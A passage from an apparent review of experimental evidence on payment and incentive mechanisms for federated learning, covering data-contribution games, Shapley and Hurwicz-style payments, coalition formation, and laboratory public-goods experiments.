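The server estimates the accuracy curve that the clients rely on by training separate models on 0, 10, 20 and more samples and measuring their accuracy. It sends the results to all the clients, and each one compares the gain from the next ten samples with its cost.

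Near the efficient total, that gain is half a percentage point. If a model's accuracy is about 95%, measuring it on 10,000 test images gives an error of roughly 0.2 points, compared with roughly 2 points on 100 images. Two training runs on the same amount of data also differ by chance. A server with few test images could therefore easily tell the clients to add data when they should cut back.

To do this, the server also needs as many samples of its own as all the clients have together, so that it can cover every total they might choose. Murhekar and colleagues assume that the server is a service provider with plenty of data sources. In their experiments everyone's data come from the same distribution, so such a server could train the model without any clients. A consortium of hospitals would have to estimate the curve another way, for instance from earlier projects.

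### Full contribution on three datasets

Doshi and colleagues tested UPBReD, which has no payments, and 2P-UPBReD, which pays clients for every extra sample until they all contribute all their data. Besides CIFAR-10, they used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and a set of Twitter messages. A client's payoff is a constant minus the model's loss on its own test data, and each client's cost per sample is a random number between 0 and 1. They also tested federated averaging in which clients choose their contributions as in UPBReD and then keep them fixed.

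The two-phase mechanism achieved about the same welfare as federated averaging with all the data, in about the same time. This follows from its design, because its second phase is that same procedure. The experiments do show that payments of 2 per sample were enough to get clients to contribute fully, and that payments smaller than the theory requires often worked too.

UPBReD almost always had lower welfare. How much this matters depends on the dataset. On Twitter, all the plotted values lie within about 0.005 of one another, while a model that guessed between two labels at random would have a loss of 0.69. In the main CIFAR-10 runs they lie within about 0.3, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. On FEMNIST the scale runs from 3 to 9, so there the choice of method matters a great deal. (Doshi and colleagues define social welfare as a sum over clients, but the CIFAR-10 values barely change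 between 10 and 80 clients, so the plots probably show averages.)

These figures all leave out the cost of data. In the FEMNIST runs, ten clients contributed between 251 and 393 samples each, or 349 on average. At an average cost of 0.5 per sample, that is about 175 per client. A model that guesses among the 62 characters at random has a loss of 4.1, so a client can't gain much more than that, even from a perfect model. With costs included, full contribution leaves these clients far worse off than if nobody had trained a model.

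Under the payment formula, the client with 251 samples would also pay the others about 219 even though it contributed all its data, and no client would choose to stay on those terms.

UPBReD probably didn't reach an equilibrium either. Clients start by contributing between a third and two thirds of their data. With the step size of 0.1 that Doshi and colleagues list for FEMNIST, the cost term lowers a client's contribution by at most ten samples in 100 rounds. At these costs, most clients would contribute almost nothing in equilibrium. UPBReD's lower welfare may therefore mostly reflect clients training on about half their data.

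The clients also estimate the value of a sample misleadingly, by dividing the change in their loss after one step of training by the latest change in their contribution. The loss usually falls because the model has trained for one more step. A client that has just reduced its contribution will therefore tend to conclude that less data is better, while a client that has just increased it will tend to conclude that more is better.

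### Two payment rules on the same task

Alkarmi and colleagues compared M^Shap, which bases payments on the Shapley value, with M^E, their adaptation of Hurwicz's mechanism, in a training run on MNIST. Three clients each had 400 images spread evenly over the ten digits, with a fifth set aside for testing. Each result is an average over three random starts.

At a cost of 0.001 per image, both rules kept all three clients in the federation and gave similar accuracy and welfare. At a cost of 0.01, some clients were worse off under M^Shap than they would have been alone, so they would leave. Accuracy was slightly higher under M^Shap, because clients contributed more data, but welfare was higher under M^E. This agrees with the theory that M^Shap makes clients collect too much data.

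Alkarmi and colleagues prove that when clients are identical, M^Shap leaves none of them worse off than alone in any Nash equilibrium. The clients in this run differed only in the particular images they held, so the departures probably mean that they had not settled at an equilibrium. Welfare under M^Shap also fluctuated visibly, which Alkarmi and colleagues attribute to clients continually adjusting their contributions.

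The settings of the run make this likely. Each client starts with 150 images, which cost 1.5 in total at 0.01 each, more than the highest possible payoff of 1. Each update changes a client's contribution by 1,000 times the estimated net gain from one more image. If more data no longer helps, an update cuts the contribution by ten images at a cost of 0.01 per image, but by only one at 0.001. Contributions count as stable once they change by less than 5 for three rounds. If that threshold is in images, the low-cost run could have stopped near its starting point, wherever the equilibrium was.

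The comparison also favours M^E because Alkarmi and colleagues did not simulate its messages or prices. Instead, they trained a model for each of many combinations of contributions and took the combination with the highest welfare, since M^E's equilibria maximise welfare in theory. Clients under M^Shap had to reach an outcome themselves using noisy estimates. A fair comparison would need a procedure that lets clients reach M^E's outcome themselves, which Alkarmi and colleagues leave to future work.

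### When clients choose their partners

In the experiments so far, all clients train one model. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) lets clients form groups, each of which trains its own model. A coordinator sells the results and pays the clients. A grouping is stable if no client would gain by switching groups or training alone.

The obvious payment rule is to split each group's surplus equally among its members, but this can leave clients switching groups forever. Suppose client A produces a surplus of 10 alone, client B produces 2 alone, and the two produce 10 together. B joins A, because half of 10 is more than 2. A then leaves, because 10 is more than 5. B follows A, and the cycle repeats.

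Hasan's rule assigns each pair of clients a value, which can be negative. Each member of a group is paid its costs plus the sum of its pair values with the other members. If A and B have a pair value of −1, both have a reason to stay apart. The rule creates a potential game, whose potential is the total of all pair values within groups. Any move that benefits the client making it raises this total, and the number of possible divisions is finite, so such moves must come to an end.

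The test used CIFAR-10 with four clients that held different mixes and amounts of photographs. Hasan fixed the protocol before the main runs, generated five instances and kept all of them. Four clients can form 15 different groups, and Hasan trained each group 25 times in every instance. That was enough to compare all 15 ways of dividing the clients into groups and measure how close an outcome came to the best one, at least for the estimated values.

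| Average welfare over five instances | |
|---|---|
| Best possible division | 20.7 |
| Hasan's pair payments | 20.7 |
| Each client trains alone | 20.1 |
| Standard method for sorting clients into two groups | 18.2 |
| One model for everybody | 15.3 |

With pair payments, the clients reached the best division in all five instances, after at most four moves. With equal sharing, three of the five instances had no stable division, and in those the clients kept moving in cycles from every starting point Hasan tried.

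In three of the five instances, the best division has each client training alone. In the other two, one pair trains together and the other two clients train alone. The best division is therefore only 3% better than having every client train alone, and a single shared model is 26% worse than the best division. The usual assumption that everyone gains from more data fails in this test.

The rule also leaves the clients very little. Clients that train alone collect no pair values, so they only recover their costs and the coordinator keeps all the surplus. In the three instances without cooperation, all four clients have a utility of zero, so every p-mean of their utilities is zero too. In the two instances with a pair, the coordinator keeps 92% and 96% of the welfare. When Hasan allowed pair payments up to 50 times higher, the coordinator's share fell to 52% and 54%, but in one of these instances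 the clients settled in a division with 15% less welfare.

Results were also worse when better accuracy was worth a fifth as much. In two instances, one client cost more than it could produce, so the scheme couldn't start. In the other three, the best stable division had 4%, 18% and 23% less welfare than the best possible division.

The coordinator has to know all the costs and estimate the pair values, and Hasan doesn't claim that the scheme is truthful. With five training runs per group, the estimate had the correct sign for 27 of 30 pairs. A less compute-intensive method, which compares the directions of two clients' gradients, was right for only 18 and overestimated the pair's value whenever it was wrong. Training all the groups took about two hours of computing per instance. Ten clients can form 1,023 groups, so the test can't grow much without a way to estimate values from fewer runs.

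### Students playing for money

The tax-and-subsidy scheme has the best evidence on how people behave, as opposed to programmed update rules, because economists tested it in the laboratory well before anyone applied it to federated learning. *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods* (Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues, 2000) compared groups with the scheme to control groups without it, which therefore had strong reasons to free-ride. The scheme immediately moved contributions much closer to the efficient level, across different group sizes and payoffs. The Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour unusually well.

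Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, repeated the test with pairs of students at the University of Bristol. In their game, each player divides 50 units between private use and a shared fund. Without payments, a selfish player puts 10 in the fund, although both would do best if each put in 20. With β close to 1/2, the equilibrium contribution is close to 20. Early contributions and the average contribution were both higher with the scheme, and theory predicted the average accurately.

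Choosing β involves a compromise, for hospitals as well as for these players. When β is exactly 1/2, any split of the total of 40 is an equilibrium, so the players might disagree about who should pay. The formulas of Bracht and colleagues give a single equilibrium at β = 0.4, in which each player contributes 16.7, or about 33 in total. At that rate, when one player adds a unit to the fund, the other's best contribution falls by only two thirds of a unit, so repeated adjustments converge.

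The players played for money, but reaching the best outcome would add little to their scores. Each player would score 125 if neither contributed, 140 if both played selfishly and 145 at the efficient level. The most they could gain from the scheme over selfish play was therefore less than 4%, about the same as in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.

Bracht and colleagues also tested a scheme in which players offer to subsidise each other's contributions before deciding how much to give. It raised contributions too, but theory predicted them less reliably. They note that earlier laboratory tests of several other mechanisms were disappointing. These included a VCG-type scheme for public goods, the Groves-Ledyard mechanism and one by Mark Walker that, like Hurwicz's, has Lindahl outcomes as its equilibria. So a scheme that works well in equilibrium may still fail if people find it hard to understand.

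These results carry over only partly to federated learning. The students knew exactly how much they would gain from every contribution, whereas a hospital doesn't know what it would gain from a model that nobody has trained, and can't easily find out by repeating the game. Contributions in the laboratory were also visible and impossible to fake. In addition, people often give more than self-interest predicts, even without a mechanism. Bracht and colleagues point out that imposed payments may weaken this willingness, which a consortium of public hospitals might otherwise rely on.

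### Clients that don't follow the rules

In the training runs, by contrast, the researchers' code determines the clients' choices. As the one exception, Doshi and colleagues let between 2.5% and 20% of the clients send false gradients, which lowered welfare with and without payments. Discarding the highest and lowest values of each gradient entry before averaging kept welfare close to its normal level. This step protects the model from sabotage, but the experiment doesn't test what a client would do to raise its own utility.

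In the MNIST experiment of Murhekar and colleagues, a client could declare that it had contributed all 100 of its images, train on none, and send back the model it received. It would still collect a subsidy of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average client's utility was 0.546, so cheating would nearly double it. The other clients would also contribute less, because the declared total would lead them to believe they had enough data.

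A client would also profit here from inflating its costs, as hospital A did. If it claimed 0.01 per image instead of its true cost of 0.005, it would get back 0.0082 per image, a profit of 0.32 on 100 images. None of the four training studies lets clients inflate their costs like this.

The payments in all four studies were only calculated, so no client could run short of cash, refuse to pay or dispute a bill. Alkarmi and colleagues modelled a client leaving by recalculating welfare as if it had trained alone. The remaining clients didn't react by contributing less or leaving, as real ones might.

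### Evidence from working federations

The interview study by Kuo and colleagues is still the most direct evidence about working federations. Its interviewees relied on contracts instead of economists' payment schemes. Interviews like these can't show how a payment scheme would perform if a consortium adopted one.

The experiments suggest one reason for the lack of interest. A consortium would have to measure costs, estimate an accuracy curve and agree on payments, yet in the tests by Murhekar and colleagues, payments raised welfare by just 2% to 4%. But every client in those tests had the same cost and the same kind of data, and payments can raise welfare more when clients differ.
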